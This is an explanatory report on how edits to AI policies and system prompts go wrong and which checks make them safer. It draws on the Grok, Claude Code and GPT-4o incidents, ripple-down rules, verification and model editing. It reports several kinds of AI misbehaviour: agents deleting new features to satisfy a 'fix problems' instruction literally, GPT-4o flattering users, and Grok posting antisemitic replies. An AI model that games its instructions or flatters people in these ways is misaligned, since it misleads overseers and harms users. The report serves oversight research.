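effect of a line = score with the full prompt − score without that line

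A positive effect means the line helps. Tests that remove one line at a time can miss lines that matter only together. If two lines both ask for short answers, removing either one may change nothing, because the other still has its effect. This matters in practice because Anthropic says the length limits did their damage in combination with other prompt changes. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 169 lines in the September 2025 version of the prompt. Removing every pair of lines from a prompt of that length would take 14,196 tests.

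The September version had also softened an older length rule, replacing a demand for "fewer than 4 lines" with a remark that concise responses are generally that short. Seven months later, Anthropic again set numerical limits. The older rule may have caused different problems or none, but a team needs a record of why it relaxed a rule before it writes a similar one.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also built tools for reviewing prompt changes and told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model that needs them. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and it will release riskier changes gradually.

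InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who thought Anthropic should at least announce changes to the prompt. Another user reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the reversal. These may have been different instructions, because the user quoted the words "short and concise," which don't appear in the limits that Anthropic removed.

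### What xAI changed in Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up largely unsupported claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a reply to a question about a baseball player's salary.

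In an explanation reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that somebody made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed xAI's review process. The company didn't identify the person or reveal the wording. The editor may have wanted the response only when the subject came up, but without the wording we can't tell whether Grok misapplied the instruction or followed it.

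Grok stopped within a few hours, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from editing them without review, and have a team monitor the replies around the clock.

In early July, xAI deliberately edited Grok's instructions. It instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*) and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Then, at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, an update to other code accidentally added a set of old instructions that xAI had stopped using. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler."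 The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

xAI used removal tests to find the cause, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the results. The company blamed three of the old instructions:

- Grok tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its response.
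- Grok should reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating the post.

The line about offending people looks risky. A reviewer could easily approve the other two, which look like ordinary style advice, but matching the tone of a thread that contained hate speech meant producing more of it.

xAI deleted the old instructions and reorganized the code. Its explanation leaves some doubt about the deliberate edits, because NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI also removed a directive from the prompt on July 8. The removal tests point to the old instructions, and xAI seems to have believed them. It restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers on July 15, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

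The incident also led to a new fault. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation that when people asked the new Grok 4 model for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave undesirable answers. xAI responded by editing the prompt again.

A test by *The New York Times* gives a broader view of side effects. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok using system prompts from different dates. Musk had promised to fix answers he considered too progressive. FlowingData (2025) quotes the newspaper as finding that, by July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left. Some of these shifts may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Still, an editor who checked only a few questions about the economy would have been misled about the overall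 effect of the edits.

### Who can change the prompt?

Even if an overseer gets every edit right, the policy can become unsafe when somebody else can change it. The May incident, for example, wasn't an overseer's mistake. Retraining a large model takes data, computing power and usually several people, which makes it hard to do in secret. But one person can add a sentence to a prompt in a minute, without programming skill, and that sentence can affect every conversation that follows.

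People can make unauthorized edits without meaning harm. In February 2025, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) quotes cofounder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone. Three months later, somebody bypassed the review process, so having one was not enough to prevent unauthorized edits.

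Readable text does make such edits easier to catch. Users found the February instruction by reading Grok's prompt, and xAI removed it as soon as they pointed it out. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding a similar change in the model's weights. Anthropic publishes old and new versions of its chatbot's system prompts, and Willison notes that this makes them easy to compare line by line.

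But this works only if the published text matches the full text that reaches the model, including anything that software adds. In July, other code added the old instructions to Grok's prompt, so an overseer who checked only the main prompt could have missed them.

### Quick to undo, easy to misdiagnose

Restoring a prompt's old wording can undo an edit in minutes, but the May change to Grok affected its replies for hours, and the Claude Code limits lasted four days. Most of that time passed before people noticed the problem and found its cause. Grok's problem was easier to notice because its posts were public and shocking, while a 3% drop in coding quality is easy to mistake for bad luck.

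In April 2025, OpenAI used both a system prompt edit and a model rollback to address a problem with GPT-4o, which allows a direct comparison of the two. A training update had made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm and started restoring the previous model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

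Outsiders then compared the old and new prompts to find the cause. The old one told the model to match the user's "vibe," and the new one told it to avoid flattery. Willison first blamed the line about the vibe, but added a correction when OpenAI said it wasn't the cause. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. When a prompt has dozens of sentences, a reader can often find one that seems to explain a fault, which is a good reason to test the suspect line before rewriting it.

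A prompt edit can also hide a fault that remains in the weights. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins because training had rewarded metaphors about creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding agent. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the habit back. This habit is harmless, but a dangerous one could return in the same way if somebody deleted the instruction suppressing it.

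### Do instruction files help coding agents?

These incidents became public because something went wrong, so they don't show what a typical instruction does. To measure that, Gloaguen and colleagues gave four coding agents the same tasks with and without instruction files. They used 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known projects whose developers had written such files.

| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
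|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Written by a model | 138 | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. But the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files (p = 0.038), so people seem to have contributed something that the models didn't.

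The agents did act on what the files said. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost, but they didn't clearly solve more tasks. Descriptions of how a project is organized didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the agent can't learn from the project's other documentation.

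*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. Khatri's simulations suggest that the experiment would have missed even a 30-point difference 43% of the time, so it can't rule out a useful effect. The files may have made little difference because, in the failed runs, the agents usually knew enough about the project but made mistakes in writing the code, which more information wouldn't have prevented.

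One instruction in Khatri's study seemed to change how an agent worked. It was a warning in a project's file that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With this file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task, down from 3.7, and finished sooner. The comparison covers only a few tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

Other studies are more favorable. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that median task time fell by 29% and average output by 20%, but it measured efficiency, not correctness. In *LH-Bench* (2026), experts wrote instructions for turning a visual design into a working website. Without them, only two of seven runs produced something that could go online. With them, Codex improved most, by 0.87 on a five-point scale, largely because it began to check its work. Google's Gemini agent hardly changed. Instructions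 may help most when they add a step the agent would otherwise skip.

Agents also break many of the rules they receive. In *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents were given the relevant user preferences as written rules, but violation rates on one benchmark still ranged from 50% to 85%, depending on the model. Software that checked for violations and had the agent revise its work lowered each rate by 15 or 16 percentage points. A mention of a specific tool is perhaps easier to act on than a preference that applies throughout a long task.

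Following an instruction literally can be as bad as ignoring it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes agents that had to fix any problems in a proposed code change. Claude Fable, the most capable of the three models, deleted the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, which removed the feature's faults and so satisfied the instruction's wording. Sonnet did this 31 times and Haiku 13, so a more capable model isn't always better at working out what an overseer meant. When a separate program reported missing features to the agents, deletions fell to zero for Fable, two for Sonnet and seven for Haiku.

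### Small changes in wording

Rewording an instruction can change how a model responds even when the meaning stays the same. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that, in prompts with worked examples, changing only the character that separates the examples could shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey, concludes that later models remain sensitive to wording, though in different ways.

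*When Stability Fails* (2026) shows why an editor who rewords a prompt needs to test both the old and new versions. Several models chose 20 genes from the same data using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. For some models, each prompt gave almost the same list every time, but the two prompts' lists had few genes in common. An editor who ran only the new prompt ten times would see ten similar answers and could wrongly conclude that the rewording had changed nothing.

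More precise wording seems to help. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and found that the ones that performed better also varied less. Technical terms and explicit instructions to act made the output more stable. But a precise instruction can still be a bad one. The Claude Code limits were as precise as an instruction can be, and they made the agent worse.

Editors have little tested advice to follow. The Claude Code handbook suggests keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a recommendation of about 300 lines and notes that nobody had tested such guidance by varying one feature at a time. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length in their data.

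An instruction that works today may also stop working when the company replaces the model, even if its text stays the same, as with the amiodarone alert. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic explains in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that examples tend to constrain these models, which can think of better approaches than the examples show. A team that changes models therefore has to retest its old instructions, including those nobody has edited for years.

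## Which checks make edits safer?

Overseers can't count on thinking of every case like the night guard. A useful check prompts them to consider such cases, or limits the damage when nobody does.

### Adding exceptions instead of rewriting rules

Ripple-down rules avoid many side effects because experts never change an existing rule. When the system makes a mistake, an expert adds an exception that applies only where the rule that caused it applies. Compton and Jansen developed the method in the late 1980s. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces it to the frustration of pathologists and engineers maintaining a program that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. A small change to one of that program's ordinary rules could have large effects elsewhere.

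A correction takes four steps:

1. An expert sees that the system has given the wrong answer for a case, and supplies the right one.
2. The expert picks one or more features of the case that justify the new answer.
3. The software tries the new rule on the "cornerstone" cases, which are stored cases that prompted earlier rules. If the rule would change the answer for one of them, the expert adds a feature that separates the two cases.
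4. The software attaches the rule as an exception to the one that gave the wrong answer, and stores the new case as another cornerstone.

The earliest version compared the new case with only one stored case. Later versions can give several answers about the same case, so a new rule may affect many stored cases. Compton, Preston and colleagues report in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that experts still usually write a precise enough rule after seeing two or three of these cases.

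### Three rules and two patients

Gaines and Compton give an example in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* from a reconstruction of the Garvan program, which identifies its diagnoses by number. One rule gives diagnosis 32 when two blood measurements, T3 and FTI, are both low. An exception changes this to diagnosis 11 when a third measurement, TSH, is high. The system used this exception correctly for one patient, case 25, but then wrongly gave case 41 the same diagnosis.

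| | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|
| T3 and FTI | Low | Low |
| TSH | High | High |
| Sick | No | Yes |
| Correct diagnosis | 11 | 15 |

Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences between the patients. The expert used one of them, that the second patient was sick, to write a third rule:

```
if T3 == "low" and FTI == "low":
    diagnosis = 32
    if TSH == "high":
        diagnosis = 11
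        if sick: diagnosis = 15
```

Case 41 now gets diagnosis 15, and case 25 still gets 11. If the expert had chosen "TSH is high" as the reason, the new rule would have changed case 25's diagnosis too, and the software would have prompted the expert for another condition.

The structure also guarantees that the new rule can change the diagnosis only for patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11 from that exception. This guarantee doesn't depend on the stored cases.

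However, the new rule applies to every future sick patient with these results, and the expert had compared it with only one other patient. Requiring all three differences would misdiagnose fewer people if the expert was wrong, but would leave more people with the original mistake. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that checking the cornerstones is "not total validation."

This method would have protected the night guard's heating. The staff complained that the building was cold at six in the morning, when it was empty and the program reached its last line, which returned "off." An exception to that line could start the heating at six without affecting the guard, whose heat comes from an earlier rule.

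The empty building would still be warm on Sundays. A stored case of a cold Sunday, with the heating correctly off, would reveal this. But the overseer couldn't write a condition that separates Sunday from Monday, because the day isn't one of the thermostat's inputs. Gaines and Compton suggest adding an input when two cases look identical but need different answers. An algorithm that learns from a fixed set of inputs can't add one.

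### The record in pathology laboratories

The original Garvan program had about 650 rules. Compton's reconstruction had about 550 simpler ones, and the rate of writing rules rose from two a day to ten an hour. Some of this improvement may have come from rebuilding a program whose correct answers people already knew.

PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, added comments to laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a doctor training in chemical pathology built its roughly 2,000 rules, and a pathologist checked its comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that couldn't exchange cases with it.

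Members of the PEIRS team then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree, to sell similar software. *Evaluation of Incremental Knowledge Acquisition with Simulated Experts* (Compton and Cao, 2006) describes a customer that had about 16,000 rules and processed up to 14,000 patient reports a day. Its pathologists needed less than a day's training and took an average of 77 seconds to add a rule. At that speed, adding all 16,000 rules would take about 340 hours.

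Adding rules didn't become slower as the systems grew, according to company logs described in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011). In one system that reached 3,000 rules over eight years, pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. But these times don't include noticing a mistake and working out why it was wrong, which pathologists do as part of their usual work.

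The published figures measure speed better than accuracy. Beamtree (2023) reports that 12 laboratories issued 85.4% of 7.5 million reports without a manual check. This shows how much the laboratories trusted the rules, but not how often the rules were right. Issuing reports unchecked also creates a problem for the method, because a pathologist can't correct a comment that nobody has read. Much of the evidence comes from the company or from Compton, who has a small shareholding in it.

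Outside medicine, an IBM project compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four were about equally accurate on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules were much more accurate on addresses from the whole country. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests this was because the people writing the rules understood what an address should look like, while the learning methods relied on statistical patterns.

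Compton and Cao used simulated experts to measure how much checking the cornerstone cases helps. Each rule from a "good" expert had a 20% probability of covering cases it shouldn't and a 20% probability of missing cases it should cover. For an "average" expert, both probabilities were 30%. Over 100,000 cases, checking the cornerstones made little difference to how many corrections the good expert had to make, but clearly reduced the number for the average expert. Compton and Cao don't claim that the simulation is realistic, but it suggests that the check would be most useful to people who make more mistakes, such as overseers who are new to a policy.

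Cornerstone cases could have exposed the edit that broke the hospital's lead alert, because a stored case of a two-year-old would have lost the alert immediately. They wouldn't have exposed the amiodarone fault, because any stored case would still have had the drug's old code. The rule would have kept passing the check while it failed for new patients.

Pathology is also a relatively easy setting, because a comment on one report doesn't affect the next patient's blood results. An exception in an agent's policy can lead the agent into situations that none of the stored cases cover.

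Ripple-down rules can also correct a system that nobody can read. *Paul Compton's home page* describes using them as a wrapper around another program, such as one produced by machine learning. The program's answer stands unless a ripple-down rule gives a different one. The overseer can edit these rules, but not the program underneath.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

Someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected, so Compton and colleagues also tried to make the software flag answers that might be wrong. For each path through the rules, the software records the values that each input has taken. If a new case has a value outside that record, the software warns the expert to check the answer. For example, a rule that infers pregnancy from laboratory results would trigger a warning the first time it applied to a male patient.

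In an early test, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The software warned them about every error, but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, using thyroid records and positions from chess and tic-tac-toe, the warnings caught many errors but not all.

The method checks each input separately, so it misses unusual combinations of familiar values. For example, if a thermostat has often run at 3 a.m. and often run in an occupied building, but never both at once, the method would give no warning the first time a guard works a night shift.

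### Proving that a policy always meets a requirement

Formal verification covers situations nobody has encountered or imagined. An overseer states a property, and software called a solver either proves that the policy always satisfies it or finds a case where it doesn't.

For the thermostat, the property might be that the heating is always on when somebody is inside and the temperature is below 20 degrees. The original program satisfies this, but a solver would quickly find a counterexample for the edited one, such as an occupied building at 15 degrees at three in the morning. The overseer doesn't have to think of the guard, because the property covers anybody at any hour.

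Verification is harder when each action affects what happens next. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) made verification practical for some small decision trees. Its method, VIPER, distills a network into a tree using Q-Dagger weighting, which produced trees about a tenth the size of those from ordinary Dagger.

They tested VIPER on a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Five numbers describe the state of the game: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The researchers wanted to prove that the paddle never misses. Each leaf of the tree gives a fixed action, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so they could write the whole game as a set of linear inequalities. They then asked a solver to find:

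a start s₀ with the ball in the upper half, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)), such that the ball doesn't return within 40 steps

Here f is the rules of the game and π is the tree. The court is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to go down and come back. If no such start exists, the ball always returns to the upper half. The same argument applies to each later descent, so the paddle never misses.

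Bastani and colleagues report on a poster that the solver took less than five seconds on the 31-node tree. It found a failure when the ball started on the right, even though the tree had earned a perfect score in ordinary play. The researchers fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, which changed the game rather than the tree. The overseer of a real machine usually can't change its environment this way.

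Their other results were more limited. For the cart-and-pole task, they used an approximation of the physics to prove that the tree brings the pole back to balance from a region around the upright position. For Atari Pong, they couldn't prove that the tree never loses because they didn't have the game's equations. They proved only that the tree is robust, which means that small changes to its inputs don't change its action. A robust tree could still follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

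An edit invalidates the old proof, because even one new threshold can change how the game plays out. But the property and the rules of the game stay the same, so an overseer can put the edited tree into the same formula and run the solver again. If the edit breaks the property, the solver returns a situation that shows how. AutoTap uses a similar search to find and repair faults in home automations.

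Researchers have since verified more complicated policies. *VESPA* (2026) cites methods for trees that act in continuous time and for policies that combine many trees. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified trees distilled from networks that send each other messages. In simulations, the original networks' safety results were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. This is good evidence about the networks, but the proof covers only the trees.

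Solvers can also analyze some neural networks directly, so readable policies are no longer the only ones that can be verified. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes tools that return a counterexample, a guarantee, or a list of unsafe regions. If the policy is a tree, though, a person can trace a counterexample to a particular branch.

A proof also shows only that the chosen property holds. Proving that the thermostat keeps people warm wouldn't reveal that it heats an empty building on Sundays. An overseer could prove that the edited Seaquest program moves the submarine up whenever the first diver's position is above zero, but the submarine might still hit a shark on the way.

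### Listing every changed action

An overseer can find side effects without stating a property by running the old and new policies on the same situations and listing every difference. The thermostat has so few inputs that a computer can try them all. With whole temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees, 24 hours, and a building that is either empty or occupied, there are 1,488 situations. The original edit changed the action in 288 of them, all between 8 and 19 degrees:

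| Situation | Before | After | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 6 am to 8 am | Off | Heat | 24 |
| Empty, 8 am to midnight | Off | Heat | 192 |
| Occupied, midnight to 6 am | Heat | Off | 72 |

The overseer wanted the 24 changes in the first row but also got 264 others. In the second row, the system heats an empty building until midnight, and in the last row, the guard is left without heat. The ripple-down exception would prevent the changes in the last row but not those in the second.

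For a decision tree with many inputs, software can compare the leaves before and after an edit instead of comparing individual situations. The resulting list of changes has one entry if the edit replaced the action in one leaf, but it can be much longer if the edit moved a threshold near the top of the tree.

The team can't test every situation for long programs and language models, so it has to use a sample. Records of the old policy's work are a good start, but the edited policy may lead to situations that the old one never reached. The team should therefore run the edited policy too, and compare both policies on all the situations that either one reaches. It should also run a language model several times in each situation.

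The number of changes is a poor measure of risk, because one changed situation might occur every night and another once in ten years. The list also omits faults that the edit left in place, because the original and edited policies make the same mistake.

### Testing on new cases

After reviewing the changes, the team still has to find out whether the edited policy does better than the original over a whole task. A held-out test can show this, and the comparison is fairer if both policies start from the same conditions.

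Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. If a policy completes n independent episodes without a serious failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below:

3 / n

After 300 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such episodes, which may be quick to run in a simulator but would take years in a small hospital. This is one reason to combine testing with verification.

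A held-out test becomes less reliable when people keep reusing it. Suppose a harmful edit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If an editor tries 20 harmful versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team therefore needs new cases for the final test, and some should come from situations missing from the training data. Otherwise, a good edit such as the asthma correction could fail.

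### Review, staged release and reversal

Reviewers working alone found only 63% of the errors in Panko's spreadsheet experiment. A reviewer might do better with a list of the actions an edit changes than with the edited text. For example, someone who sees on the list that the heat will go off in an occupied building will probably ask who is inside. Panko's experiments didn't test this, since participants looked for faults in formulas.

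The reviewer also has to be willing to reject edits. Participants in the CoExplain study accepted about 90% of an AI tool's suggestions, perhaps without enough scrutiny. The software should also ensure that nobody can bypass review the way somebody did at xAI.

Staged release limits how many people a bad edit can affect. A team can first run the edited policy in the background and record what it would have done while the old policy stays in control. The team then gives the edited policy control of a small share of cases, such as one hospital ward, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong.

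Each stage must cover enough cases for a fault to appear. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 cases, and a 95% chance in 3,000. Somebody also has to notice the fault. The broken lead alert should have appeared about 208 times a day, so software that counted alerts could have flagged the problem within a day or two.

Whether staged release reduces harm depends on how people discover faults. If a team investigates only after ten complaints, releasing the edit to 5% of users makes those complaints take about 20 times as long to arrive, so about as many people are harmed before the investigation starts as in a full release. The benefit comes during the investigation. If finding the cause takes four days, the fault affects one-twentieth as many people in that time as it would after a full release. Staged release brings the same benefit when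 a scheduled check finds the fault, because the timing of the check doesn't depend on the number of complaints.

Reversing an edit quickly shortens the last part of an incident. To do this, the team has to save the complete previous version, including any text or settings that other software adds. Deciding in advance which results will trigger a reversal also helps avoid arguments during an incident. But reversal can't undo harm that has already happened, and the old version may no longer be right. For example, if a hospital had updated the amiodarone rule to use the drug's new code, restoring the previous rule would have stopped the alerts for new patients.

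### What regulators require

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for planned changes in advance. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

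Under the guidance, a manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

A plan approved in advance suits edits that people can foresee. The maker of a sepsis model, for example, might get permission to move the treatment cutoff within a stated range after a specified test. Such a plan is less suited to correcting unexpected problems. Nobody could have planned a fix for the asthma rule before discovering that the model had learned it, unless the plan covered a broad class of corrections.

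The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between planned and unplanned changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change after release that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

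Under the Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought can take on the provider's legal duties for that system. These requirements won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Neither the American nor the European rule depends on the length of an edit. Changing one number in a sepsis policy may require a new assessment, because it can alter which children receive treatment. Rewriting the whole program to make it easier to read probably doesn't require one, provided that every action stays the same. A list of changed actions would help a manufacturer show which kind of edit it made.

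## When is editing better than retraining or overriding?

Good checks make an edit safer, but an overseer may not need to edit the policy. They can instead retrain it with a different reward, alter a neural network's internal workings, choose another policy, or override the bad outputs, though these methods also cause errors.

### Retraining with a new reward

A reward function is often a few numbers that somebody chooses, usually by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight self-driving projects whose researchers described their process also used trial and error.

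Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent for a simple game. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst.

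The researchers then calculated the best policy for each person's final reward function, so poor learning couldn't explain a bad result. When the food and water were in neighboring corners, 83% of the reward functions led to the right behavior, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. More than half of the participants had therefore written a reward function that rewarded the wrong behavior in at least some layouts.

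One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, so numbers that look sensible as ratings of individual states can lead to bad behavior. If the agent stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps, while a trip to the food can end in a long walk back, hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step. Its best policy is to drink forever and never eat. Most participants (83%) rated states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

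Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. Of 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a function that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, a rejected function scored 138,092 and the same person's final choice scored 1,031. A team that changes its algorithm may therefore have to redesign the reward.

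This was a single game, and participants designed a reward from scratch instead of correcting one. But the correct policy for the game takes only two lines:

```
if thirsty: go to the water and drink
else: go to the food and eat
```

This task would be easy for anyone who could edit the policy directly. A walking robot is easier to retrain than to edit, because few people could write down how hard each motor should push at every moment, but anyone can reward the robot for the distance it covers. Editing works best when the overseer knows the right action, and retraining when they can only recognize a good result.

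Retraining also lets the rest of the policy adapt, as it did when the SCoBots agents learned to play Pong without seeing the enemy. However, it can change behavior the team meant to leave alone. OpenAI trained its models with a reward that led them to mention goblins, but applied it only when they were using a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality as with it. If the policy had been a program, an engineer could have confined the habit to one personality with an "if" statement.

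### Changing a network's weights

An overseer can also correct a neural network without first turning it into a readable policy. Researchers have mostly used this approach to change facts in language models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, explain the leading method, "locate-then-edit," with the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is." Darrieux was a French actress, and the test edit replaces the model's answer, "French," with "English":

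1. Software finds the word and the layer of the network that most affect the answer. The word is often the last one in the subject's name, which here is "Darrieux."
2. The software searches for internal values, m, that would make the model answer "English" if the layer produced them.
3. It changes the layer's weights, W, by an amount Δ, so that the layer's input for this word, k, produces values close to m.

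To find Δ, the software minimizes:

Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ (facts to change) + λ · Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ (text to leave alone)

In the second sum, m is whatever the layer already produces, so a larger λ gives more protection to the model's other knowledge.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that a Llama 2 model had answered wrongly. The edited models got 38.5% of them right on average, compared with about 96% in earlier research. The two locate-then-edit methods did better than average, at 55.2% and 58.5%. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer as it went along and ignored anything it wrote afterwards, which hid mistakes such as repeating a name over and over.

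An edited model may also learn to connect two words without learning the fact. Liu and colleagues used a popular method called MEMIT to edit a Llama 3 model. On one set of facts, the model gave the new answer 98% of the time, but it also gave that answer 69% of the time when the sentence said "is not" instead of "is." Some of those answers may not come from the edit. If an edit changed Darrieux's mother language to English, for example, an unedited model could still truthfully say that it is not English. On another set of facts, the figure for "is not" was only 6%. A different test gave clearer evidence, in which an edited Qwen model produced the new answer 93% of the time but was right only 37% of the time when the researchers asked whether the new statement was true.

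A single edit usually has minor side effects, but these add up over many edits. Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods, making 1,000 edits one at a time. Afterward, the models answered an average of 9.3% of the edited questions correctly, or about 3% if the best method is excluded. The average score for preserving unrelated knowledge was 21% across all six methods. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Llama models scored zero on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic after 100 medical edits with MEMIT, and produced nonsense such as random punctuation. A newer method, AlphaEdit, preserved most of the models' abilities.

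MEMIT lasted longer in the tests reported in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3's general abilities declined rapidly after about 1,000 edits and had almost disappeared by 2,000. The researchers applied the edits in batches of 100, so 2,000 edits changed the weights only 20 times. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT works better with larger batches.

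Zhang and colleagues traced the collapse to a small part of the weights. They split each weight matrix into patterns and kept only the strongest ones, which made up 5% of the matrix's total strength. These alone recovered about 63% of the model's original performance. Repeated edits gradually distort these patterns, so they built a filter that removes the part of each edit that would affect them. With the filter, models kept much more of their general ability, even in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) presents another method, which left a model's scores on three language tests nearly unchanged after 500 edits, while two rival methods reduced them to almost zero after 100.

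Newer methods have made weight editing much safer, but these studies tested edits to facts, not to an agent's actions. A new action in one leaf of a decision tree affects only the inputs that reach that leaf, whereas a weight edit can change other behavior too, and only testing can show what else it changed.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

People can use their knowledge better when software first divides a network's activity into parts they can understand. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to do this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. These are additional networks that describe the original network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to words about nursing.

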